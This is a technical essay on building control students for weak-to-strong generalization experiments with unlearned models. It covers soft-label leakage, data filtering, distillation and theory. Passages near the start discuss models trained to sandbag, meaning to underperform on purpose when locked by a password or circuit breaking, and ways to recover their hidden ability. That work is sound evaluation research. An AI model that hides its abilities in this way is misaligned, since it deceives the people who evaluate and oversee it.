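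Locking also trains the model to use the hidden ability, since half of the training consists of strong answers. In most of the tasks, the researchers had first made those answers better than the original model's. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this may make the hidden behavior unusually "salient," meaning easier to recover through fine-tuning than a naturally hidden ability. Unlearning instead trains against the answers wherever they appear. For both reasons, a student would probably recover less from weak labels after unlearning than the locked models did.

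In their reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers gave no demonstrations and only marked the model's own answers right or wrong. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It worked much less well on MATH when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct solutions to reward. Fine-tuning first on a few medium-quality answers often made the later training faster. Weak labels might therefore be useful as a first step, but the reinforcement learning that follows requires someone who can recognize a correct answer, and weak-to-strong experiments are meant for cases where nobody can do this reliably.

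### Locks that fine-tuning did not open

Later work suggests that fine-tuning is not always so effective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested several ways to recover ability from Mistral models that sandbag, or underperform. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken," meaning they were trained, much as in RMU, to disrupt their own internal activations when certain material comes up.

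| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

*Accuracy in percent. The last three rows are averages over five trials.*

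On the locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning, whose results also varied a lot from trial to trial. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did better, as it did on the unlearned Yi-6B model that Xu and colleagues tested. Circuit breaking also works more like unlearning than locking does, so the circuit-broken results may better predict what a weak-to-strong student would do.

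These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who noted that recovery depends on both how well a model is locked and the method used to unlock it. But the new results give researchers a reason to try prompting too when fine-tuning recovers nothing.

A score can also recover for reasons unrelated to the task. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, the model underperforms because its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, tells it to. Training raised its performance, but the post attributes this to a general loss of the ability to follow system prompts. Unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse could mislead in the same way if training on weak labels undoes the refusal. Comparing refusals with wrong answers before and after that training would help detect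 this.

### What soft labels can carry

The probabilities in a soft label can contain information about questions the student has never seen.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, demonstrated this with random facts. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and assigned each at random to one of 1,000 classes. After a GPT-2 teacher memorized the assignments, Behrens and Zdeborová trained other copies of GPT-2 on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Students trained on labels for 20% of the sequences classified 21.3% of the others correctly, compared with 52.4% for students trained on 50% and 65.2% for students trained on 80%. Guessing would give about 0.1%.

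A simpler model explains how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has d weights, w, and chooses between two classes by the sign of a score:

z = w · x

A soft label reveals the score itself, because z can be calculated from the probability. Each labeled example is therefore one equation in d unknowns. Once the student has d independent equations, it can solve for w and reproduce the teacher's answer to every question, including the ones held back. If the teacher has memorized n examples and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, this requires:

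ρ · n ≥ d

A teacher of this kind can memorize up to about 2d random labels, so the condition can hold. For example, with 1,600 weights and 2,400 memorized labels, a student that sees 80% of the labels has 1,920 equations, which is enough to recover the other 480 labels even though they are random. In experiments of this size, Behrens and Zdeborová found that students passed 99% accuracy on the missing labels almost exactly where the formula predicts. A hard label gives only the sign of z, which narrows down the weights much less.

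The weights of larger networks are harder to solve for. The GPT-2 students that saw 80% of the sequences learned from about 4.8 million label probabilities, far fewer than the model has weights. None reproduced the teacher exactly, but they still recovered most of the missing labels.

How much a soft label reveals depends on its temperature, τ, which controls how the teacher's scores become probabilities:

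p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A temperature near zero gives one answer all the probability, which turns the soft label into a hard one. A very high temperature gives all answers nearly the same probability, so the label carries almost no information. A fairly high temperature between these extremes makes the differences among the unlikely answers visible. Much of the leaked information was in the small probabilities of those answers, and deleting them lowered students' scores on the missing data.

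In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, if the supervisor has learned both sets of facts, its soft labels for one set could give the student information about the other. The student could then score above chance on the second set even if unlearning had removed every fact.

The leak would probably be much smaller in a typical weak-to-strong experiment. The GPT-2 students had the same design as their teacher and received 1,000 probabilities per label, whereas a label for a four-choice question has only four. But a leak is still possible with so few probabilities. In a toy example with three classes, soft labels raised accuracy on random held-out points from about 30% to about 50%.

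The simplest precaution is to use hard labels when testing for retained facts. Another is to choose a supervisor that never learned the held-out facts. Making one by unlearning would be risky. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (2025) describes how labels from an unlearned classifier can still help reveal which examples belonged to the class it was supposed to forget.

### Hard labels can leak too

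Hard labels carry less information, but they can still pass on a teacher's preference that has nothing to do with the data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a teacher to favor a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students came to favor the animal more than any student in a control group did. The median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points.

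The effect is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models, as weak supervisors and strong students are. Between Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, only 18% of students exceeded every control, and their median increase was 1.9 points. This was still well above chance. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written, a form of soft labeling, and the preference passed to them more consistently and with less training.

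A preference for an animal is much simpler than a scientific concept, so this is weak evidence that a supervisor's knowledge would pass to a student the same way. It still matters for one control, where a copy of the unlearned student trains on unrelated questions. If the weak supervisor labels those questions, the labels might carry traces of its knowledge of the concept. Using correct answers from an independent source as labels avoids this problem.

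Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, 2026) found a case where hard labels leaked more than soft ones. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts, then used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter student. A text counted as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens (short pieces of text), continued with exactly the next 50. The soft-label and hard-label students memorized similar amounts overall, but the hard-label student memorized 2.7 times as many of the texts that the teacher had memorized and an ordinary model of the student's size had not.

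Raising the temperature also had opposite effects in the two studies, increasing the leak in the experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová but reducing memorization in those by Borkar and colleagues. This may be because they measured different things. A hard label for a whole text is a passage the teacher wrote, which can include a memorized sentence word for word, and softening the probabilities blurs that sentence. A hard label for a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so it can't contain a memorized sentence. The results of Behrens and Zdeborová are therefore probably the better guide for multiple-choice questions, while those of Borkar and colleagues matter more if the weak supervisor writes out its answers.

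### Why to test both

Leakage might seem to favor hard labels, but the two kinds also train the student differently. In ordinary training, the push on the student's score for an answer is proportional to the difference between the label and the student's own probability:

push = label − student's probability

Suppose an unlearned student has kept enough knowledge to give the right answer a probability of 0.9, while its unsure supervisor gives its preferred answer 0.55. If the supervisor prefers the wrong answer, the right answer gets a soft label of 0.45 or a hard label of 0. The soft label does less harm because it is only 0.45 below the student's probability, while the hard label is 0.9 below. If the supervisor prefers the right answer, the soft label of 0.55 is still 0.35 below the student's probability and trains the student to lower it, while the hard label of 1 is 0.1 above and trains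 the student to raise it.

Whether hard or soft labels work better depends on how often the supervisor is right. If its confidence is 55% and accurate, it is right on 55% of such questions. The average hard label for the right answer is then 0.55, and the average soft label is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. Hard labels give the right answer more weight on average but vary more from question to question. They might therefore work better for a student with many similar questions to average over, and soft labels for one with only a few. If the supervisor is overconfident, the two kinds of label become more alike.

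Soft labels can also keep a student from outperforming its teacher. In another experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where the total starts again from zero after 112. Some teachers had memorized their training examples but had not yet learned the rule. Students trained on labels softened by a high temperature matched these teachers and also failed to learn the rule. When the temperature was low enough to make the labels nearly hard, students could learn the rule and outperform their teachers, given enough examples. The labels were correct in both cases, so the extra information in the soft labels about the teacher's solution held the students back.

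An experiment with only soft labels could therefore miss a gain that hard labels would allow, or mistake leaked knowledge for a gain. One with only hard labels could miss recovery that gentler training would permit. Behrens and Zdeborová used a control that could help separate these effects. They gave each example the soft label of a different example with the same correct class, which keeps the class but breaks the link between the example and the remaining probabilities. A weak-to-strong experiment could instead match questions by the supervisor's preferred answer. If students trained on the original soft labels did better than students trained on the shuffled ones, the supervisor's probabilities for each question must have helped. Part of that help might be legitimate, because the probabilities also show which questions the supervisor was unsure about. For independent facts, testing on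 questions whose answers the supervisor never learned would show whether the rest came from the supervisor or from the student's own memory.

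## Students that never learned the concept

A student that never learned a concept has nothing to recover, so anything it gains from weak labels must come from the labels and its general abilities. Researchers have made students like this, or close to it, by stopping pretraining early, by pretraining on images without labels, by filtering a concept out of the pretraining data, and by training a new network to imitate an unlearned model. So far, they seem to have trained only the early checkpoints and the image models on a weaker model's labels.

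### Stopping pretraining early

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from partway through training, to trace when a model can first outperform a weak supervisor. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same two families. The task was reward modeling, with one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for the test.

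The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, did not outperform their supervisors. Later checkpoints did, and performance improved for a while before leveling off with some fluctuation. The pattern was similar in both model families and on both datasets.

An early checkpoint lacks general ability as well as the concept, so a student's failure at that stage would not show that weak labels achieve nothing without prior knowledge of the task. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints more often at the start, so the first 15 cover less than 3% of pretraining, when the model is still learning ordinary English. A student at that stage might fail because it cannot understand the two replies, regardless of what it knows about helpfulness. It may also be no stronger than a smaller, fully pretrained model.

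The researchers also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations, using correct labels. They then compared how well the probe's accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss predicted weak-to-strong accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

| Students and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
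| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four settings, but some of this link comes from the method itself. The paper describes its students as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the weak labels could only draw on features the model already had. The probe measures nearly the same thing with correct labels. Both scores also rise early in pretraining, which would make them correlate anyway. The high R² for Pythia therefore suggests that the early checkpoints would have done poorly with any labels, even correct ones. This fits the paper's theorem, in which success depends on a good starting point, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing one concept.

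A rare concept that a model learns late in training would make a better test. The researcher could look for a checkpoint that already comprehends text well but can't learn the concept from a handful of correct examples, then compare it with a slightly later one that can. This takes little compute with public checkpoints, although the two would also differ in everything else the model learned in between.

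### Images without labels

Burns and colleagues' image experiment avoids this problem by using students pretrained without labels. The supervisor, AlexNet, labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. The students were two DINO models. Burns and colleagues froze each one, trained a linear layer on top of it with AlexNet's labels, and tested the result on another 10,000 photographs.

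| Student | AlexNet alone | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Both students outperformed AlexNet by several points. This is the clearest published case of weak-to-strong generalization in students that had never learned the labels. The stronger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling, because that ceiling was much higher.

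Unlabeled photographs can still teach a network a good deal about the categories. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recolored versions of the same photograph. Two crops of a dog photograph may have little in common except the dog, so the network does well if it represents the dog rather than the background. Photographs of similar dogs then tend to get similar representations, even though the training uses no labels. DINO's training photographs also came from ImageNet. People had chosen them to illustrate its categories, often with one main object in view, so the selection carried some information about the categories even without the labels.

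The linear layer therefore had to attach names to groups that largely already existed. Burns and colleagues call the students' knowledge of the task latent because they were pretrained for it only indirectly. In terms of the unlearning experiment, these students had never seen the answers but had probably formed something close to the concept. A student that had never seen a dog would be a harder test.

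Indirect exposure doesn't guarantee a gain either. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, but the moves they played weren't necessarily the best. On chess puzzles, some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's answers than with no fine-tuning.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to prevent a language model's exposure to a concept is to delete the text about it and pretrain on the rest. Developers are interested in this mainly as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. If a model never learns a dangerous subject, an attacker has no existing knowledge of it to recover.

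O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered hazardous biology out of the data for a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their filter had two stages:

1. A word search looked for terms typical of the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need any further check.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

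The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Each filtered model was then trained on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count, which makes the two a well-matched pair. The filtered models scored at chance when judging each answer without the alternatives, and showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects.

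Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with replacing only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. When they deleted documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they replaced only words and phrases, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

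### How well filtered models resist fine-tuning

Filtered models usually take longer to learn the missing subject than unlearned models take to recover it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as the unlearning method RMU, and token removal took 13 times as many.

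Results from *DETER* are less reassuring. *DETER* removed the most medical 20% of a web corpus and measured how much text from PubMed, an archive of medical research, a filtered model with about a billion parameters would need to match an unfiltered one.

| Training | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
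| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

One hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, by contrast, a much smaller model pretrained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million tokens to catch up. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but how they measured success probably explains part of the gap. *DETER* used the fastest learning rate and schedule found, and scored each model on how well it predicted more PubMed text. A model can improve at that by learning how medical papers usually read, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, which is closer to what a weak-to-strong experiment measures.

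Slow learning is desirable in a safeguard, but a control should learn no more slowly than a model that is simply ignorant of the concept. This rules out the most resistant model in the table. *DETER* interrupted ordinary pretraining every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on medical text, which actively suppressed the model's medical knowledge. If that model did badly with weak labels, the suppression could be the cause. A model trained on filtered data without suppression is a better control.

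Filtered models seem able to use information about the missing subject when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. This is a weakness if filtering is meant as a safeguard, but it is encouraging if the filtered model is meant as a control, because it suggests that filtering leaves the general skills for handling the subject in place.

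### What the filter misses

No filter catches every example, and language models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents with only occasional snippets of French.

Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions to see how much mistakes matter. Filtering became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a similar result for a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When the filter missed even a little of the Spanish, the model became much better at Spanish.

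A filter can catch more hazardous text by removing anything doubtful, but it then removes harmless text too. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of the hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering worked even with imperfect labels if the model was large enough to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, though the filtering lowered performance in all areas.

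If the filter misses relevant text, the never-exposed control still learns something about the concept and scores too high, which makes the unlearned student appear to have retained less than it did. If the filter removes too much, the control scores too low and the unlearned student appears to have retained more. A researcher who can train two controls could therefore filter the data leniently for one and strictly for the other. A student that never learned the concept but is otherwise normal should score between them.

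*Beyond Data Filtering* also proposes selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates missed documents better. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that the filter flags as belonging to the subject updates only that part, and the developer sets its weights to zero after pretraining. Documents that the filter missed also mostly updated the reserved part, so zeroing it still removed much of what they taught. The resulting model relearned biology about as slowly as one trained on strictly filtered data, but the method made pretraining on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

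This could be useful in a weak-to-strong experiment because one pretraining run would supply both students. The full model, which has learned the concept, can go through unlearning, and a copy with the reserved part deleted can serve as an approximate control.

### What neighboring subjects give away

Even with a perfect filter, a student might work out part of the concept from the remaining text, just as some facts about Wu and colleagues' invented families could be deduced from others. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge, and a classifier for medical knowledge won't remove it.

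A comparison of two versions of token filtering suggests that a model can learn something useful about medicine from medical words it is never trained to predict. In one version, those words stayed in the text, so the model could still use them when predicting the words around them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The largest model needed about four times as much fine-tuning to catch up when the words were replaced than when they were left in.

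Removing neighboring subjects may not help much. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested a stricter filter that removed medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology instead of 85 million, only 8% more. Stricter filtering also deprives the control of ideas it would need to learn the concept from labels. Some of this loss occurs even when the filter is supposed to spare related subjects. In *DETER*'s largest models, document filtering made correct answers to medical questions less likely, as intended, but it also had about a third as much effect on biology questions.

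Inference from neighboring knowledge spoils the control only if it lets the student answer questions about the concept before seeing any weak labels, because such a student was never ignorant of the concept. If the student can answer them only afterward, the labels must have helped it put together what it knew, which is the effect the experiment is meant to detect. The researcher should therefore test the control before training it on weak labels, preferably after some practice with the question format on another subject.

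A student that never learned the concept could still do well on a task that only requires recognizing the subject, so such a task would be a poor test of the concept. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as unfiltered models, perhaps because unfamiliar words stand out, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

The other shortcut is to exploit patterns in how people write multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their original four-choice test, well above the 25% expected by chance. They also trained filtered models on false documents about the hazardous subject, hoping to make them more resistant, but the models' scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting such cues. Weak labels could do the same,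 since they are also partly wrong text about the relevant subject. Removing questions that a model can answer from the answer choices alone, as O'Brien and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Filtering requires labeling the entire pretraining corpus. Lee and colleagues found a way to get a similar student with far less labeling. Their arithmetic experiment had shown that a model can keep a skill in its weights while its outputs match those of a model that never learned it. They reasoned that if the skill no longer affects the outputs, a new network trained only on those outputs should not acquire it.

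Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps. They first make the original model unlearn the skill in the usual way. Then they distill the unlearned model, the teacher, into a student network that has the same design but starts from random weights. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

The experiments used two small models. The goal was to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean, and to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model. MaxEnt, one of the three unlearning methods tested, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when given the unwanted material. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

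They then fine-tuned every model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and kept the fastest recovery. Models that had only gone through unlearning regained Korean or multiplication quickly. The distilled students were much slower, and in some cases relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. Results were weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where it had also produced the worst teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and nearly 7% on the operations it was supposed to forget. Distillation therefore seems to depend on how well the unlearning step went.

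The student still sees the forgotten material during distillation. Half of the text in the language experiment was Korean, and the student was trained to match the teacher's uninformative predictions on it. The student therefore did not learn to predict Korean, but it is not quite the same as a model that has never seen Korean.

The teacher's soft labels might also leak traces of a concept still in its weights, as in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments. Lee and colleagues' students relearned slowly, which suggests that little leaked, but those tests used small models and broad skills. Anyone removing separate facts should also run a retraining test on the distilled student.

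### Damaging the network instead of starting over

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. UNDO (short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is Lee and colleagues' cheaper version. The student begins as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original weights the noise replaces. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α and β both at 1 it is a fresh network. Distillation then repairs the damage, and because the teacher doesn't display the unwanted skill, it should restore only the student's other skills.

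More damage made it harder for the students to relearn the concept, but repairing them took more compute. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably, and resistance grew roughly in line with the compute used. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. β mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

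Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. When the teacher and student are the same size, running the teacher adds roughly a third to the compute for each step. By that estimate, UNDO would use between 80% and just over 100% of the compute needed for retraining, and most of its advantage would come from avoiding the labeling.

When Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge of hazardous subjects from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the model relearned them more slowly in every configuration they tried, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. They suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was pretrained on. A student damaged this way would also have a lower ceiling.

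Nobody seems to have used either method before weak-to-strong training, but a researcher could unlearn a concept, distill the result into a fresh or damaged network, and train both the unlearned model and its distilled copy on the same weak labels. The two would behave almost identically before this training, but the copy should have much less hidden knowledge of the concept. If the unlearned model then scored 80 and the copy 74, the six-point difference would roughly estimate how much of the unlearned model's score came from knowledge that unlearning had left in its weights. The estimate would be too high if distillation had also lost other useful abilities that the unlearned model's outputs rarely showed. Training both on correct labels for an unrelated task would help to check for this.

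### Cost and fidelity

The available students differ in what they cost and in how closely they resemble an ordinary strong model that happens to lack one concept.

| Student | Cost | Main departure from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | almost nothing if public | lacks most general ability |
| Image model without labels | almost nothing if public | has probably formed the categories |
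| Model with filtered data | a second pretraining run | knows what the filter missed and lacks some related subjects |
| Model with selective gradient masking | one run for both students | may keep traces outside the deleted part |
| Unlearned model distilled into a fresh network | about one pretraining run | inherits the damage from unlearning |
| UNDO | 60% to 80% of the training steps | also keeps some of the old weights |

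O'Brien and colleagues' filtering classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, so nearly all the extra compute for a filtered control goes to the second pretraining run. This makes the control feasible for small models but not for the largest ones, where weak-to-strong results matter most.

O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so for one subject researchers don't need to pretrain a second model. They could unlearn the subject in the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control. But the subject is hazardous, which limits what anyone should train the models to do or publish about the results. The unfiltered model also scored only about 50% on the original questions, where chance is 25%. The supervisor's score would fall between the two, so the performance gap would be narrow and PGR noisy. Medicine is a safer subject, and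 Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, small enough for a well-funded academic group to pretrain its own pair.

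## Where a gain over the supervisor can come from

A researcher who has built a never-exposed control still needs to know roughly what score to expect from it. Mathematical studies of weak-to-strong generalization offer predictions, but they differ in how they explain a student's gain over its supervisor. Some attribute it to pretraining, others to the student's size, architecture or training procedure. None models unlearning, so applying their results to an unlearned student requires inference.

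### A starting point near the target

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* represents a concept as a direction in space. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the true answer depends only on how far x extends along a target direction v*:

y = f(v* · x)

The student predicts f(w · x), where f is a fixed curve and w is the student's own direction. The supervisor predicts f(v_weak · x). All these directions have length 1, so the dot product of two of them measures their alignment, from 1 (identical) to 0 (at right angles). The supervisor's alignment with the target is at least γ > 0, so its labels carry some information about the target.

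The model represents pretraining as unlabeled data that vary more along one direction, v, than along any other, with λ measuring the excess. The student starts at an estimate of v, found by principal component analysis. If ρ, the alignment between v and the target direction v*, is high, pretraining puts the student near the target before it sees any labels.

The theory covers hard concepts, for which f has no overall linear or quadratic trend to point the student toward the target. The simulations use f(z) = z³ − 3z. A student that starts in a random direction fails on such a concept because its initial alignment with the target is only about 1/√d, and training on a number of examples proportional to d barely improves it. This is true even with correct labels, so the student's ceiling would also be low.

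The outlook is better for a student whose initial alignment is at least some threshold τ. Within that region, the average training step pulls the student toward the target despite the supervisor's errors. After T steps, the expected squared distance between student and target satisfies:

E‖w_T − v*‖² ≤ r^T · (2 − 2τ) + (1 − r^T) · (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where r = 1 − δμ/d

The full bound has one more term, which vanishes as d grows. The symbols are:

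- w_T is the student's direction after T steps, and E is the average over random training examples.
- δ sets the learning rate, which is δ/d.
- μ is the curvature of the loss, or how strongly it pulls the student toward the target.
- G limits the size of the gradients from single examples, whose average squared length is at most G · d.
- φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can shift the average gradient.

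The first part of the bound, the squared distance at the edge of the region, shrinks as T grows, and a floor gradually replaces it. The bound therefore falls at first and then levels off. Lowering the learning rate reduces the floor's first term, 7δG/μ, but further training cannot reduce the second, 2φ²/μ², which comes from the supervisor's bias. Because the bound limits only the student's distance from the target, it guarantees a gain over the supervisor only if the supervisor is farther from the target than the bound.

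The paper tested this in simulations with 200 dimensions and a supervisor whose alignment was 0.5. Students with initial alignments of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 trained on the supervisor's labels for 2,000 steps. The student that started at 0.1, just above a typical random start of about 0.07, never outperformed the supervisor. The students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did outperform it, then leveled off and slowly drifted back toward its level. The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on f, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away, an alignment of roughly 0.64.

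However, an alignment of 0.7 is already better than the supervisor's 0.5. The successful students started closer to the target than their supervisor, so these runs show that a student can keep and extend an advantage from pretraining, but not that weak labels can create one.

A language model that loses one concept keeps its grammar, its reasoning and most related ideas. If unlearning instead returned the student to a random start, the theory would predict failure with either weak or correct labels, but that is a much more extreme case than unlearning normally produces.

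### What the student brings and what the labels add

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, split the task into two directions:

y = σ_e(β_e · x) + σ_h(β_h · x)

The direction β_e is easy to learn but specific to the task, while β_h is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. The curves σ_e and σ_h determine how each direction affects the answer. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but not much use elsewhere, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but carries over from other subjects.

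Moniri and Hassani's supervisor is a two-layer network with random initial weights. After one large-scale training step on correct labels, its first layer aligns with β_e but not with β_h. The student starts out aligned with β_h from pretraining. One step on the supervisor's labels aligns it with β_e while preserving β_h, so it has both skills and the supervisor has only one. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget β_h.

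The effect of unlearning on this gain depends on which direction it removes. If it removed β_h, the student would start where the supervisor started. A step on the supervisor's labels could not teach it β_h, since even correct labels fail to do so in one step. The student would learn β_e and probably end up near the supervisor's level. Removing β_e would change almost nothing, since the student in this model starts without it and learns it from the labels.

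A narrow scientific concept is probably more like β_e. A student could then lose the concept completely, relearn the basics from weak labels and outperform its supervisor by using general reasoning that unlearning did not affect. A good never-exposed control should show the same gain, since the gain would not come from recovering the concept. But Moniri and Hassani prove only that the student's weights align with both directions, not that its test error is lower.

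Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with vaguer prior knowledge. The true reward is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = Σ r_k(θ_k · x), for k = 1 to K

Each task k has its own direction θ_k and curve r_k. The supervisor is a small network specialized in one task, κ. Pretraining gives the student a subspace V_κ that contains θ_κ, but not the direction of θ_κ within it. V_κ has s dimensions, far fewer than the d dimensions of the full space. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in V_κ and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores for them.

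Narrowing the search greatly reduces the number of examples needed to find the direction. The student needs on the order of s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the whole space needs about d^(p−1), where p is at least 3 and increases with the difficulty of the curve. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the student's target neurons with favorable starting points reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had drifted toward the target task's direction.

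This is a precise version of the claim that weak labels elicit knowledge a student already partly has. However, the student's alignment error on the target task cannot fall below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns θ_κ while keeping its knowledge of the other tasks, which the supervisor lacks, so a test of task κ alone might show no gain.

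Their student resembles one that has lost the concept "tiger" but kept "cat," "big" and "striped." If unlearning removed only the exact direction, a small number of weak labels could restore it. If it removed the subspace too, the student would have to search all 1,024 dimensions, which would take about 23 times as many examples if the s^(3/2) formula holds that far. The true number could be higher because the student could no longer generate relevant inputs. The amount of weakly labeled data needed may therefore be a better measure of what survived unlearning than the final score.

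### Gains without pretraining

In other models, students outperform their supervisors with no pretraining at all. Moniri and Hassani have an example in ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalizing large coefficients. The penalty that minimizes the supervisor's error is:

best penalty = σ² · d / n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels, d is the number of input features and n is the number of training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller penalty fits some of the noise, and a student with a well-chosen penalty can remove part of that noise. If the student has fewer examples than features, this works only under an extra condition. If the supervisor's penalty is already at or above the best value, the student cannot outperform the supervisor this way.

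Greater size alone can also let a student outperform its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in two-layer networks where the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The student has many more neurons than the supervisor, and neither is pretrained.

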